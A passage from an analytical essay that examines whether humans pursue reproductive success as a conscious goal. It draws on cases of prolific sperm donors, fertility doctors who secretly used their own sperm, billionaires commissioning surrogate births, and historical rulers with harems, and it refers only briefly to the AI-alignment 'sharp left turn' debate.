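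This expected child adds as much to the man's inclusive fitness as one he raises himself, which would cost him hundreds of thousands of dollars. If the bank accepts him, he has to donate about once a week for six months to a year and avoid sex for two or three days before each donation, but the bank pays him. Gwern thinks the chance of acceptance in Britain is well over half, so with ten children per donor, the expected number there would be more than five.

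Men whom sperm banks reject can offer their sperm online. *Online sperm donation* (Freeman, Jadva and colleagues, 2016) studied Pride Angel, a British website that connects donors with people who want sperm. In early 2014 it had 5,299 registered donors and 17,367 registered recipients, more than three for each donor. But recipients can choose whom they contact, and only 70 of the 383 donors surveyed had had a child through the site. Donors also risk a partner's disapproval, and in some American states a court may treat a man who donates privately as the legal father. These drawbacks could put off a man who only mildly wanted more descendants, but they are small compared with the work and expense of raising even one child, which many of the same men willingly take on.

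### Limits on donors

Most rules about donor numbers exist to reduce the risk that half-siblings unknowingly have children together. The Irish Times' *The serial sperm donor*, a reprint of a 2021 New York Times article, lists several. Germany allowed 15 children per donor at a clinic, and the UK allowed ten families of any size. The United States had only a professional guideline of 25 children per donor in a population of 800,000. Dutch guidelines also set a maximum of 25 children, and clinics there may now use one donor for no more than 12 families.

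A man can avoid these limits by dealing with parents directly, because the Dutch rules set no maximum for private donors. He can also donate in several countries. *Regulering in Nederland van massadonatie in internationale context* (2025), an article in a Dutch law journal, concludes that an April 2025 change to Dutch law does not prevent mass donation across borders.

But men can also have large numbers of donor children without trying. The Dutch current affairs programme Nieuwsuur found in 2025 that clinics in the Netherlands had produced at least 85 mass donors, and that one popular clinic had done so knowingly for years. Gwern quotes an American donor whose sperm bank told him that five children would be a safe estimate, but who later discovered that some donors had dozens. The founder of an American registry for donor families said she had met men who were shocked to learn they had more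 than 200. Such men wanted money, or to help a few families, so having many children is evidence of a man's goals only if he knew about them and tried to have them.

### Louis and Simon Watson

A Dutch donor who goes by the name Louis said he aimed for about 200 births so that some child would one day come looking for him. He stopped donating in 2002. The New York Times reported that he probably had more than 200 children and that one group of half-siblings had so far identified 70 of them.

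Louis's reasoning explains both why he wanted so many children and why he stopped. Suppose each child has a 1 per cent chance of ever looking for him. With n children, the chance that at least one will do so is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each child independently had a 1 per cent chance of finding Louis, the chance that at least one would find him is 22 per cent with 25 children and 87 per cent with 200, but another 200 would raise it only to 98 per cent. A man who wanted reproductive success would value the second 200 children as much as the first. Louis wanted to matter to someone, which is close to the wish to leave something behind that psychologists have tried to provoke by reminding people of death. The genetic link was useful to him because it would give a stranger a reason to find him.

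Simon Watson, a British donor who finds most of his clients on Facebook, told the BBC in 2016 that he had more than 800 children. According to the Progress Educational Trust, a British charity concerned with fertility and genetics, Watson said that "usually one baby a week pops out" and had been donating privately for 16 years. One baby a week for 16 years makes 832, so his estimate may come from multiplying instead of counting births. He hoped to reach 1,000 within four years and set a world record that nobody would ever break.

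If another donor reached 2,000 children, Watson would fail to hold the record, even though all his own children would still exist. Natural selection also depends on comparison, but with the whole population. A gene becomes more common only if its carriers have more offspring than other people do, and one rival donor makes almost no difference to that. A man who cared about spreading his genes would therefore hardly care about losing the record.

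Watson also said that he wanted to "get as many as possible", which comes closer to stating the goal of reproductive success than anything Louis said. It's hard to tell whether he wanted this apart from wanting the record. One way to find out would be to see whether he kept donating after someone else had put the record out of reach. He charged £50 for each donation, so money may have been part of his motive, although a private clinic would have cost his clients at least ten times as much.

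### Jonathan Meijer

Jonathan Meijer, a Dutch musician and former teacher, began donating in 2007, when he was about 26. Nobody knows how many children he has, and the figures he has given have changed considerably.

| When | Number of children | According to |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–16 | 8 | Meijer, speaking to a woman who had just had his child |
| 2017 | 102 through 11 Dutch clinics alone | Dutch health ministry |
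| 2017 | At least 175 | Meijer, when the same woman confronted him |
| 2021 | About 250 | Meijer, in an email to the New York Times |
| 2021 | Several hundred, perhaps 1,000 | Stichting Donorkind, a Dutch foundation for donor-conceived people |
| 2023 | 550 to 600 | Reports of the court case against him |
| 2024 | 550 | Meijer |
| 2024 | 3,000 | A Netflix documentary |

Meijer calls everything above 550 speculation. In a later summons against him, Stichting Donorkind thought the true number was probably many times higher, and it cited other people's estimate of 3,000. Meijer's own figures are also hard to reconcile. He says that since 2019 he has donated only to families that already had one of his children, but younger siblings could hardly account for an increase from 250 children in 2021 to 550 two years later. Either he gave the newspaper a number that was far too low, or he kept accepting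 new families.

In *There cannot be too many people on Earth*, an interview with the Swiss magazine Schweizer Monat, Meijer said he grew up as one of eight children in a traditional, religious family. He had seen how painful childlessness was for people at his church, and he thought of donating when a college friend turned out to be infertile. After registering at a clinic, he advertised online, expecting two or three requests a year, and received about ten a day. He said he had never planned a particular number. He also believes that God created the world for people to work on their souls, and that they have a duty to create new life.

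Stichting Donorkind and the mother of one of Meijer's children sued him in 2023. According to Above the Law (2023), he argued that he had a right to decide whether to donate, and that he acted in prospective parents' interest, not his own. The court in The Hague ordered him to stop donating to new parents. CNE.news (2023) reported a penalty of €100,000 for each violation, but DW's *Dutch court orders sperm donor to stop after 550 children* (2023) reported €10,000. The judges also found that he had lied to parents about how many children he had (DutchNews, *Mass sperm donor plans to sue Netflix over "Man With 1000 Kids"*, 2024).

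Meijer's lies count against the idea that he wanted only to help. Someone who only wanted to give infertile people children would not mind if they chose another donor, so he would have no reason to hide information that might lead them to do so. Meijer gave women a number that kept them from looking elsewhere. The health ministry and Cryos, a large Danish sperm bank, said he had also signed agreements to donate at only one clinic. He told the New York Times that he did not remember being told of any such restriction at Cryos. A volunteer for the foundation found his photograph on private donation sites beside the names "Lukas" and "Martijn", but he denies ever donating under a false name.

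In his emails to the newspaper, Meijer gave a motive that fits this behaviour better. He wanted "to do something really big with just a little bit of help", and he valued the recipients' appreciation and his warm memories of them and the children. He would receive that gratitude only if he was the donor. Gratitude doesn't fully explain his donations, because Cryos sent his sperm under an alias to women he never met, who could not easily thank him. But those children could still add to his sense of having done something big.

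Meijer's account of why he stopped is the best evidence that he did not value descendants above all. He told Schweizer Monat that he had been so absorbed in helping people that he forgot his "own needs in life". He wanted to marry one woman and bring up a large family with her. If his deepest wish had been to have descendants, donating would have met his own needs unusually well. He may have had another reason to stop, since Cryos told a client in 2019 that it no longer distributed his sperm. But he could still donate privately, and by his own account he gave most of that up to have a family, which would give him fewer children than donating could.

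He shows little sign of thinking in terms of genes. Stichting Donorkind later went back to court over his YouTube channel, where he gives advice on relationships and traditional living. According to Skipr, a Dutch health care news site, the claimants also wanted to stop him expressing distrust of the theory of evolution. The judge did not forbid this. Someone who rejects evolution can still want his family line to continue, but is unlikely to have adopted inclusive fitness as his goal.

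### Other prolific donors

DutchNews' *We have to stop this man* (2026) reports on a 43-year-old man from the Groningen region who had fathered at least 121 children and was still donating that August. Nieuwsuur's journalists, who spoke to dozens of mothers, thought the true number was probably much higher. He had donated to several sperm banks, including one in Denmark, but mostly approached women online. He had also sat on a government commission that evaluated the Dutch donor law in 2019.

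The mothers said he lied about his number of children and hinted he would break off contact if they pressed him. He had sent some of them sexually suggestive messages and offered to conceive the child through sex. He declined to be interviewed, so his motive remains unknown. A desire for sex could explain the messages but not the donations to sperm banks, which could be explained by money or a wish for descendants.

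Sex was central for Ed Houben, a Dutchman who had fathered about 100 children by 2016 through what donors call natural insemination. This is a slow way to have as many children as possible, since a sperm bank can divide one donation among several women and send it abroad. Houben also kept records of his children and held two gatherings a year where they could meet him. Ari Nagel, a mathematics professor in New York who had 76 children by 2021, combined trips to inseminate women with visits to his children on their birthdays. He said he loved having kids and enjoyed seeing how happy the families were. Both men spent time with their existing children that they could have spent conceiving more.

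Kirk Maxey began donating as a medical student in the United States and thought he might have 400 children. He said it had seemed wrong for women to go without a family when donating was so easy. According to Lahl (2010), who campaigns against the fertility industry, his conscience began to trouble him about 15 years later. He published his genome so that his children and their mothers could learn about the children's health, and he complained that the industry neither counted donors' children nor tested donors properly. A man who wanted descendants might also care about their health, but he would not regret the lack of a limit on their number.

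### Doctors who secretly used their own sperm

Fertility doctors have had an even better opportunity, because they could choose the donor without telling the patient. Bertold Wiesner, who worked at a London clinic in the mid-twentieth century, may have had between 300 and 600 children, and some estimates reach 1,000. DNA tests showed in 2019 that Jan Karbaat, who ran a clinic near Rotterdam, had at least 68. Donald Cline, a doctor in Indianapolis, had about 50 known children when The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, discussed his case, and later DNA tests raised the count above 90. The Hospitalist (2021) reported that investigators and DNA tests had identified more than 30 American doctors who used their own sperm without telling their patients.

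Shoshannah Tekofsky offered such a doctor as an example of a fitness maximizer in the discussion of *Deprecated*, the essay she later withdrew. Gwern replied that none of these doctors had come close to maximizing fitness. They did not lobby or bribe their colleagues to use them as the exclusive donor. None of those Gwern had read about seemed to have spent any money on having more offspring, and they lived as comfortably as other doctors. With a few million dollars in savings, one of them could have paid for a dozen surrogate pregnancies. Gwern thought that ordinary human incompetence could not excuse the failure, because writing a cheque takes no special skill.

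Tekofsky answered that she had assumed surrogacy was mostly illegal, and that lobbying or bribing colleagues might have exposed a scheme that was already succeeding. The second point is somewhat convincing, because a doctor who had secretly fathered 60 children risked prison, or at least his licence, if a colleague grew suspicious. Surrogacy was also a poor option for many of these men. Before in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, a surrogate could carry only a child conceived from her own egg. The first IVF birth was in 1978, six years after Wiesner died. All but one of the American cases reported in The Hospitalist took place before 1990, when paid surrogacy was still new.

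But Gwern's conclusion still holds despite these objections, because the doctors also ignored cheaper and safer options. They could have donated to sperm banks in other cities, or offered free treatment to women who could not afford it. Wiesner's clinic also used the sperm of a neuroscientist, Derek Richter, who had about 100 children in his first three or four years as a donor. Wiesner may not have been able to supply every patient himself, but a man who wanted above all to spread his genes would have been reluctant to let another man father that many children. A rich man can also spend money in the way Gwern describes. Pavel Durov, the founder of Telegram, has offered to pay for IVF for women who use his sperm.

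Convenience probably explains many of the cases. Before AIDS led clinics to switch to frozen sperm, which they could store and test, they often needed a fresh sample at the time of the appointment, and the doctor was available to provide one. Philip Peven, a Detroit doctor who delivered about 9,000 babies, told two of his biological children that medical students and young doctors had often donated or sold sperm in the late 1940s. According to BioEdge, a bioethics news site, he said he continued the practice to help women whose husbands were infertile. Peven was defending himself to children whose mothers he had deceived, so his explanation deserves some suspicion. But if most doctors had wanted descendants, they would have had a reason to continue secretly after clinics adopted frozen sperm, and very few appear to have done so.

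One participant in the exchange asked whether any of these men became fertility doctors in order to have children this way, or whether they noticed the opportunity once they were in the job. Someone who had planned it from the start would be much stronger evidence of an explicit goal. Gwern's argument rules out the idea that these doctors cared only about having descendants. They may still have valued descendants a little, as one good among several, but apparently not enough to pay for more.

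### The five tests applied

The table applies the five tests to the men whose cases say most about motive.

| Test | Louis | Watson | Meijer | Groningen donor | Fertility doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took a cheap route to offspring | Yes | Yes, and charged for it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Searched for new routes | Not known | Moved from sperm banks to private clients | Many clinics, websites and countries | Several sperm banks, websites and countries | No sign |
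| Gave up other pleasures | Not known | No sign | Much of his time, until 2019 | Not known | No |
| Recruited relatives | No sign | No sign | No sign | No sign | No sign |
| Had no stopping point | No, stopped in 2002 | Aimed for a record, then "as many as possible" | No, mostly stopped in 2019 by his account | Still donating in 2026 | Varied |
| Probable aim | A child who would look for him | A world record | Gratitude and doing something big | Unknown | Convenience, and perhaps vanity |

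Only the test about relatives could show that a man wanted copies of his genes and not just descendants. Meijer had seven siblings, and 100 donor children fathered by a brother would have carried, on average, as many copies of his genes as 50 more children of his own. Yet he discussed his family with interviewers at some length without mentioning any attempt to persuade a brother to donate. This is weak evidence about any one man, because a journalist might not have thought to ask. But if several men had tried to recruit their brothers, some of the coverage would probably have mentioned it.

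Watson is the best candidate for someone who values having many descendants for its own sake. The evidence is a few sentences from a television interview, and most of them were about beating other people. Ties van der Meer, the director of Stichting Donorkind, who has donated sperm himself, thought that some donors were almost competing to father the most children. If he is right, rivalry can make donors behave like fitness maximizers for as long as the competition lasts.

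### What ordinary donors say

Surveys can show whether less prolific donors often want to pass on their genes. *Motivations of Sperm Donors* (Nikou, Won and colleagues, 2020) classified up to three reasons given by each of 586 American donors. Money was among the reasons for 65 per cent of them, while 28 per cent gave only altruistic reasons. That leaves 43 men, so at most 7 per cent of the sample mentioned passing on their genes without also mentioning money. Men whose main reason was to pass on their genes had a median age of 30, compared with 26 for the rest. Some of these older donors may have begun to doubt that they would have children in the usual way, though the researchers did not test this.

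Men who donate sperm online may care more about having offspring than sperm bank donors do. In a Dutch study, researchers compared nine internet donors with 35 sperm bank donors. More than 80 per cent of the men said altruism was their main motive. But six of the nine internet donors also reported a desire to procreate, compared with 22 per cent of the sperm bank donors, and five of the nine felt they had good genes to pass on, compared with 31 per cent. With only nine internet donors, one different answer would change their result by 11 percentage points. The internet donors avoided sperm banks mainly because they wanted to know the parents and hear how the children were doing. Freeman and colleagues cite similar findings from Bossema and colleagues (2014), whose study included five men who had donated informally.

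Freeman and colleagues' own, much larger survey asked 383 Pride Angel donors to rate possible motives from 1 (not at all important) to 5 (very important). The median rating was 5 for helping others, 4 for passing on their genes and 2 for payment. Yet the 70 men who had conceived children through the site had between one and ten each, and 57 per cent of them had three or fewer. Some had also donated elsewhere, and others may have wanted more children than recipients would give them. Even so, wanting to pass on one's genes seems to be a common and modest wish, much like the Belgian patients' preference for a genetically related child.

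All these men had a reason to give respectable answers. People who use donor sperm often ask why the donor did it, and few would choose a man who said he wanted to have more children than his rivals. The list of motives on Pride Angel also had no item about sex, although 44 per cent of the men said they would prefer to donate through intercourse. Only a third of the men who had conceived children had done so through intercourse, perhaps because many women refused. The men had chosen to take part, and Pride Angel's co-founder was one of the researchers.

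Interviews could explore the motives behind such answers, but very few researchers have interviewed men with many donor children. *The Experiences of Recipients and Donors in an Unregulated Sperm Donation Context*, a project at Leeds Beckett University, included interviews with three. Family relationships were central for one of them. Another saw donation as a free market, and the third said he wanted to help people, though the researchers thought his ego might also be involved. One of the three claimed that at least 70 to 80 per cent of online donors would help a woman conceive only if she had sex with them. He may have been exaggerating, since he was describing his competitors.

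All three men turned away women they considered unsuitable, for reasons that included health, weight, income and choice of partner. They said a responsible donor should make sure the child would be well cared for. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible might also refuse a woman, either to help another sooner or because he expected her child to die young or remain childless. But he would have no reason to worry about a mother's weight if her child was likely to grow up and have children.

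## Rich men who have dozens of children through surrogates and clinics

A rich man can pay for children who will legally be his, whereas a sperm donor depends on women who want a child and will raise it as their own. The rich man buys eggs from donors, a clinic fertilises them with his sperm, and doctors transfer each embryo to a surrogate, who has no genetic tie to the baby. Several surrogates can be pregnant at once, so he can have more children than one woman could bear. Long, Foldy and Wei (2025) reported in *The Chinese Billionaires Having Dozens of U.S.-Born Babies Via Surrogate* that some Chinese clients never set foot in the United States. They send their genetic material to a clinic there and receive a baby, at a cost of up to $200,000 per child.

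### What a billion dollars could buy

If a surrogate birth costs $200,000, a billion dollars would pay for 5,000 of them. If housing and care cost another $30,000 a year until each child turned 18, the total would be $740,000 per child, and the same money would cover about 1,350 children, probably more than any ruler with a harem ever had. A man who tried this would have trouble finding enough surrogates, since American clinics produce only a few thousand surrogate births a year.

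Surrogacy is also an expensive way to have children. Varsity, a student magazine at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, found an agency in China that charged 600,000 yuan, or about $84,000, although surrogacy is illegal there. A man could spend less by paying for the IVF of women who agree to use his sperm. The table assumes an IVF cycle costs $20,000 and two in five cycles lead to a birth.

| Route | Approximate cost to the man per birth | Births for $1 billion | Who usually raises the child |
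|---|---|---|---|
| American surrogate | $200,000 | 5,000 | The man, or people he employs |
| Surrogate through the Chinese agency | $84,000 | 11,900 | The man, or people he employs |
| Paying for other women's IVF | $50,000 | 20,000 | The mother |
| Donating to a sperm bank | Nothing, since the bank pays him | No cost, but clinics may set limits | The mother |

Using American surrogates may cost a man up to $150,000 more per birth than funding IVF, and he also pays for the children's upbringing. In return he gets legal fatherhood and control over the children's lives. A man who wants heirs cares a great deal about both, while one who only wants his genes copied has little reason to.

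American law does little to limit how many children a person can have through surrogates. White and Riddle (2025) noted in *Bizarre discovery of 21 children in LA home raises questions* that no federal rules govern surrogacy and that states make their own. They were reporting on a couple near Los Angeles who lost custody of 21 children after an allegation of child abuse. Long and colleagues put the couple's total at more than two dozen, nearly all born to surrogates within four years. A client can also split a request among agencies so that none of them sees the full number. The owner of one Californian agency described helping a Chinese parent who wanted 100 children and had done this.

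### Xu Bo

Xu Bo, a Chinese video game developer born in 1977, founded Duoyi Network and is worth about $1.1 billion. In 2023, clerks at a Los Angeles family court noticed his name appearing repeatedly on surrogacy petitions. He was seeking parental rights to at least four unborn children, and the court found that he already had or was expecting at least eight more.

Judge Amy Pellman called a confidential hearing, which Xu attended by video from China. Attendees told Long and colleagues that he hoped to have about 20 American-born children who would one day take over his business, all of them boys because he considered boys superior. Nannies were raising several of his children in Irvine, California. He had not met them yet because, he said, he had been busy with work. Judges normally approve such petitions quickly, but Pellman refused his. NDTV's *Chinese Billionaire Has Over 100 Surrogate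 Children In US* reports that a social media account linked to Xu later said he had won an appeal.

Accounts linked to Xu also posted that he wanted "50 high-quality sons" and that "having more children can solve all problems", as Burleigh (2026) reports in *Chinese billionaire who has fathered more than 100 children*. In November 2025 his former partner, Tang Jing, alleged that he had 300 children. Duoyi replied that after many years of effort he had "only a little over 100", born through surrogacy in the United States. When the Wall Street Journal investigated, a company representative said much of the newspaper's account was untrue but would not say which parts. The company later accused the newspaper of fabrication and said only 12 of the children had been born in the United States.

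Duoyi has therefore given two incompatible accounts of where the children were born. If the figure of 12 is right, Xu probably had few or no more American children after 2023, when the court counted at least 12. Later reports suggest that he kept trying. 星島日報's *代孕母竟不知委託父母 中國富商個案揭產業黑洞* (2026), from a Chinese-language newspaper in the United States, describes a Californian surrogate who repeatedly asked to meet the intended parents without success. Leaked documents obtained by CBS named Xu as the father. CBS News' *U.S. surrogate for Chinese billionaire says she trusted agency to "protect surrogates"* (2026) reports that the head of her agency said he did not know Xu was building a massive family. 台灣大紀元's *美國代孕母親首發聲 中國富豪逾20孕母懷孕中* (2026) relays a claim that more than 20 American surrogates were pregnant for him that September. It comes from the Taiwanese edition of the Epoch Times, a newspaper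 hostile to the Chinese government, and is weaker evidence than the documents.

The figure of 300 children comes from a dispute over money. Xu says he transferred 819 million yuan to Tang between 2012 and 2018 and that she still owes him about 300 million. The Star's *China entrepreneur claims US$42 million from ex* (2025) quotes her reply that she and Xu had planned a "big family of 300 children" and that most of the money went on living costs. A large number of children would support her account of the spending.

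Xu's case is stronger if he had few children and they cost little to raise. 凤凰网's *多益网络账号被封！曾公开老板100多个孩子* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, describes a post in which the company Duoyi responded to a court judgment with a group photograph of the children and an estimate of what they cost. The estimate was 24,000 to 29,000 yuan per child per year, or roughly $3,500 to $4,000. At the higher rate, raising even 300 children for seven years would have cost about 61 million yuan, a fifth of the disputed sum. But the estimate left out rent, utilities and the wages of nannies and teachers, which were probably the largest expenses. Many people who saw the photograph thought AI had generated it. The company's account on Weibo, the social media site where the post appeared, was blocked by late August.

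### Sons, daughters and heirs

Xu's wish for sons could be consistent with caring about his genes, even though a daughter carries as many of them as a son. In 1973 Robert Trivers and Dan Willard argued that parents in unusually good condition can gain more descendants through sons, because a very successful male can have far more offspring than a very successful female. A billionaire's son could hire surrogates as his father did, using eggs from any number of donors, while a daughter who wanted genetic children would have to supply the eggs herself. Choosing boys also costs little, because clinics can test an embryo's sex before anyone pays a surrogate to carry it.

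However, Xu reportedly wanted boys because he thought them superior and meant them to run his company, reasons that have nothing to do with grandchildren. People close to the company of Wang Huiwu, a Chinese education executive, told Long and colleagues that he had 10 girls, using American models and others as egg donors, and aimed to marry the girls to powerful men. Each man chose the sex that suited his plan for increasing his family's power. Xu's accounts also described imagined marriages between his children and Elon Musk's.

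If Xu had cared only about the company, he could have hired a capable manager or adopted one. He wanted his own sons to lead it, which suggests he wanted a dynasty, with the firm and the bloodline continuing together. But a dynasty with only one company to run doesn't require 100 children. If each son had a one in ten chance of being fit to run it, twenty sons would give an 88 per cent chance of at least one suitable heir, and fifty would give more than 99 per cent. Further sons would add almost nothing to that chance.

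The numbers attributed to Xu kept rising, from about 20 American-born children to 50 sons to more than 100 children. Some of the increase may come from counting different groups of children. If he is still commissioning more, he is closer to having no stopping point than Jonathan Meijer, who mostly stopped donating sperm so that he could find a wife. Xu may want more children because he now values having descendants for its own sake. He may also enjoy the distinction of having so many, since he calls himself "China's first father", and that title gives him a reason to keep having more children than other men.

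Affection is a weaker explanation for why he has so many children, because in 2023 he was arranging to have more before he had met several of those he already had. He may love the children he knows. India Weekly describes a video in which children run towards the camera shouting "Daddy!", with a caption asking what could be cuter.

### Shigeta, Durov and Musk

Mitsutoki Shigeta, the son of a Japanese telecommunications billionaire, was about 24 when Thai police found nine babies and their nannies in a Bangkok flat in August 2014. DNA tests showed that he was the father. He had at least 13 children through surrogates in Thailand, and some reports put the number higher. The authorities took the babies into care and investigated possible human trafficking. Shigeta sued for custody, and in February 2018 a Bangkok juvenile court made him the sole legal parent of 13 children, finding that he could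 afford to raise them and had no history of bad behaviour. By then Thailand had banned commercial surrogacy for foreigners, partly because of his case.

Mariam Kukunashvili, the founder of a fertility company that had supplied some of Shigeta's surrogates, told reporters in 2014 that he wanted 10 to 15 babies a year for the rest of his life and had asked about freezing sperm so that he could continue in old age. One would expect somebody who values descendants to look for new ways to have them as his fertility declines. According to Kukunashvili, he also said that he wanted to win elections and could use his family's votes. This can hardly have been his main reason, since even 15 children a year for 50 years would give him only 750 voters. She said he also told her that leaving many children was the best thing he could do for the world. Shigeta's lawyer told the court that he wanted a large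 family. If Kukunashvili reported him accurately, he passes the test of having no stopping point more clearly than Xu does. But she had a business to defend, and he has hardly ever spoken in public.

Pavel Durov has used a much cheaper method, sperm donation. By late 2025 he had six children with three partners and, by his account, at least 100 more through donations in 12 countries. He wrote in 2024 that he first donated about 15 years earlier, when a friend asked for help having a baby with his wife, and that the head of the clinic then told him good donors were scarce and it was his civic duty to donate more. He no longer donates, but a clinic still has his frozen sperm, and he has offered to pay for IVF for women who use it.

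Durov's will treats all these children equally. "They are all my children and will all have the same rights," he told the French magazine Le Point, in an interview that Burleigh quotes. An equal split of a $12.1 billion fortune among 106 children would give each about $114 million. Genetic descent clearly matters to him, since strangers would inherit this money because they share his DNA. But he told the magazine that none of them would have access to it for 30 years, because he wanted them to live like normal people and make their own way. The oldest donor children would by then be in their mid-forties, too late for the money to help most of the women among them have more babies. Someone who wanted more grandchildren would give his children the money while they were young. Durov seems to value having descendants and treating them fairly, and to care less about whether they have children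 themselves.

Musk has 14 known children with four women, some of them born through IVF or surrogates. He often warns the public about falling birth rates and has described having children as his contribution to solving the problem. That motive alone would give him no reason to prefer his own babies to other people's. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that he had texted the mother of one of his children that they would need surrogates to reach "legion-level" before the apocalypse. He dismissed the article and, according to India Weekly, has also denied trying to expand his bloodline through acquaintances.

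Musk has fourteen known children, far fewer than he could afford. The $44 billion price of Twitter in 2022 would have covered 220,000 births at $200,000 each. He fathered most of his known children with women he knew, which takes far more of his time than donating sperm anonymously would. He evidently wants more children than most people do, and perhaps wants them to be his own, but he has put far more money and effort into his companies.

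### Billionaires with two or three children

Lack of means is probably not the only reason most people ignore reproductive success. If it were, billionaires should pursue it more often than anyone, because they know about genes, can buy any treatment, and many have spent decades working towards a single large goal. Bill Gates, Warren Buffett and Mark Zuckerberg have three children each, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, has two, although one per cent of a billion-dollar fortune would pay for 50 surrogate births. Gates and Buffett have instead given tens of billions of dollars to charity, mostly to benefit people unrelated to them.

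Long and colleagues mention five Chinese clients who had or wanted at least ten children through surrogates, though some of the five may be the same person. Others must go unreported, because American courts usually hear surrogacy cases in private. But even if there were 100 such clients, all of them billionaires, they would make up only about 3 per cent of the 3,028 billionaires Forbes counted in 2025.

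Having a hundred children would bring scandal and could end a marriage, so rich men who don't do this may still care somewhat about having descendants. Their restraint suggests that they care more about their reputations and marriages. Many of them could also have had more children cheaply and quietly, for example by donating sperm before they became famous.

Most customers of the surrogacy industry also want ordinary families. *The Chinese trend of buying babies abroad* (Marsden, 2026) reports that nearly a third of babies born to American surrogates between 2014 and 2020 were for foreign parents, and over 40 per cent of those were for parents from China. Parents from China therefore accounted for roughly one in eight babies born to American surrogates. Chinese clients include same-sex couples, older parents and women who fear what pregnancy would do to their careers, and they usually want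 a typical number of children. There is little sign that being able to pay for surrogacy makes them want more.

### Imitating Musk

Nathan Zhang runs IVF USA, a network of clinics in the United States and Mexico with many wealthy Chinese clients. He told Long and colleagues that most used to be trying to get around China's one-child policy, which the government abandoned in 2015. More recently, some have begun to order dozens or even hundreds of children in the hope of "forging an unstoppable family dynasty". "Elon Musk is becoming a role model now," he said. One businessman wanted more than 200 children at once. When Zhang asked how he planned to raise them all, the man had no answer, and Zhang turned him away.

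If Zhang is right, adults can pick up the goal of having very many children from someone else's example. Surrogacy had been available for decades, and these men could have afforded it before they heard about Musk's family. Musk may have made the idea seem possible, or even admirable. His example can spread much faster than any inherited wish for children, because the people who imitate him don't have to be his descendants.

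But Zhang's clients are a tiny and unusual group, and imitating Musk doesn't explain how all of them began. Tang says that she and Xu spent over a decade paying for their large family, so Xu probably started before Musk became famous for having many children. The imitators may also want to be like Musk more than they want descendants. A man who orders 200 babies without considering who will raise them seems to have copied the number without much thought for the children. If rich men began competing over something else, some of these clients might well lose interest in having more children.

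## Royal houses, noble families and ancestral lines

Kings and nobles wanted dynasties long before Xu Bo did. They arranged marriages, kept pedigrees and worried about heirs, and some critics of the evolution argument think they were consciously pursuing something close to fitness. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* asks what else drove the old nobility, "with all their talk of bloodlines and legacies". A stronger claim is that furthering the bloodline was the main goal of most elites throughout most of history. If so, the exceptions to premise 2 include whole ruling classes, who had this goal without knowing about genes.

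One reader objected that people often knowingly pass up chances to make their genes more common relative to other people's. This is a good objection to the claim that humans value inclusive fitness, but a weaker one to a claim about bloodlines, because a duke could care a great deal about his descendants and not at all about gene frequencies. We can find out what he valued by looking at choices in which having more descendants would have meant giving up something else, such as a title, an undivided estate or the family name.

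### Despots and harems

Rulers with harems are the best evidence for the claim. Laura Betzig's *Despotism and Differential Reproduction* (1986) drew on accounts of how people settled disputes in over a hundred societies. Where a few men could decide disputes in their own favour without fear of punishment, they also tended to have many more wives and concubines than other men, and so more children.

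Before reliable contraception, a ruler who only wanted sex with many women would also have had many children, so record-keeping is better evidence of planning than the number of children. According to Robert van Gulik, a historian of Chinese sexual customs, officials at the Tang court noted the date of each of the emperor's successful unions, each consort's menstruation and the first signs of pregnancy. These notes would have helped an emperor who wanted more children, but a court also needed them to establish which boys were his and which was the eldest.

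Moulay Ismail, who ruled Morocco from 1672 to 1727, is the standard example of how many children one man can have. Guinness World Records credits him with 888. The psychologist Dorothy Einon argued that he could hardly have had so many, given how seldom women are fertile and how often pregnancies fail. Oberzaucher and Grammer (2014) tested her claim with a computer simulation in *The Case of Moulay Ismael*.

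Oberzaucher and Grammer started from a report by Dominique Busnot, a French diplomat, that by 1704 Ismail had 600 sons by four wives and 500 concubines. Adding the expected number of daughters gives about 1,171 children in the 32 years since he took the throne at 25. In their simulation, the chance of conception depended on the day of the woman's cycle and fell slightly as Ismail aged, and some pregnancies failed and some infants died. They ran it with three published sets of conception rates. Two came from couples in long-term studies. The third, by Wolfgang Jöchle, came from rape victims and from women whose husbands were German soldiers home on brief visits. Jöchle thought that rare sex or strong emotion might trigger ovulation.

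| Conception rates | Sex acts per day needed for 1,171 children | Harem size beyond which more women added no children |
|---|---|---|
| Wilcox and Weinberg | 1.43 | About 70 |
| Barrett and Marshall | 1.63 | About 65 |
| Jöchle | 0.83 | About 110 |

So Ismail could have had that many children if he had sex about once or twice a day for 32 years, without long interruptions for illness or war. At once a day, he would have reliably reached the total only with Jöchle's rates, which depend on the doubtful idea that sex can trigger ovulation. The simulation also can't show that Busnot was told the truth. But even half as many children would be an enormous number, and whether Ismail wanted them matters more than the exact total.

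Busnot reported that midwives suffocated the concubines' daughters at birth, while the four wives could keep theirs. If so, Ismail's own household killed several hundred of his children. A surviving daughter could have given him grandchildren and would have taken almost none of his resources, though he might have had reason to favour sons, who could have had more children. Killing a newborn can let its mother conceive again sooner, because she stops breastfeeding, but Ismail would have gained very little from this, since he already had several times as many women as he could keep pregnant.

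By Busnot's account, he executed men who merely looked at the women in his harem, and strangled or mutilated women he suspected of adultery. This protected his paternity, but concubines had to leave the harem at 30, and he punished them in the same way even after they had left and were no longer bearing his children. Jealousy explains that better than a wish for descendants does. Oberzaucher and Grammer suggest that he may have kept the surplus women to deny them to other men. A man who cared about his share of the next generation would have a slight reason to do this, but so would a man who wanted to humiliate his rivals.

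### Sons and ancestors in China

Confucian teaching made having descendants an explicit duty. The fourth-century BC philosopher Mencius said that there are three ways to fail one's parents, and that having no descendants is the worst (Mencius 4A:26). He used the point to excuse the legendary emperor Shun for marrying without telling his parents. According to a later commentary, the duty exists because a man who leaves no son ends the sacrifices to his ancestors. Continuing the sacrifices required at least one son in each generation, because a daughter joined her husband's family and made offerings to his ancestors.

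Elite families met the duty to continue the family line better than others. In *Ancestry Matters*, Xi Song, Cameron Campbell and James Lee (2015) reconstructed some 20,000 male lines from eighteenth- and nineteenth-century China. Lines founded by high-status men grew faster for the next 150 years, mainly because they were less likely to die out and less because surviving members each had more sons. Sijie Hu's study of lineage genealogies from 1400 to 1900 also found that higher-status men had more sons, mostly because they married more often. Both results would be expected if people were trying to keep a line going, but also if rich men could simply afford more food and a second wife.

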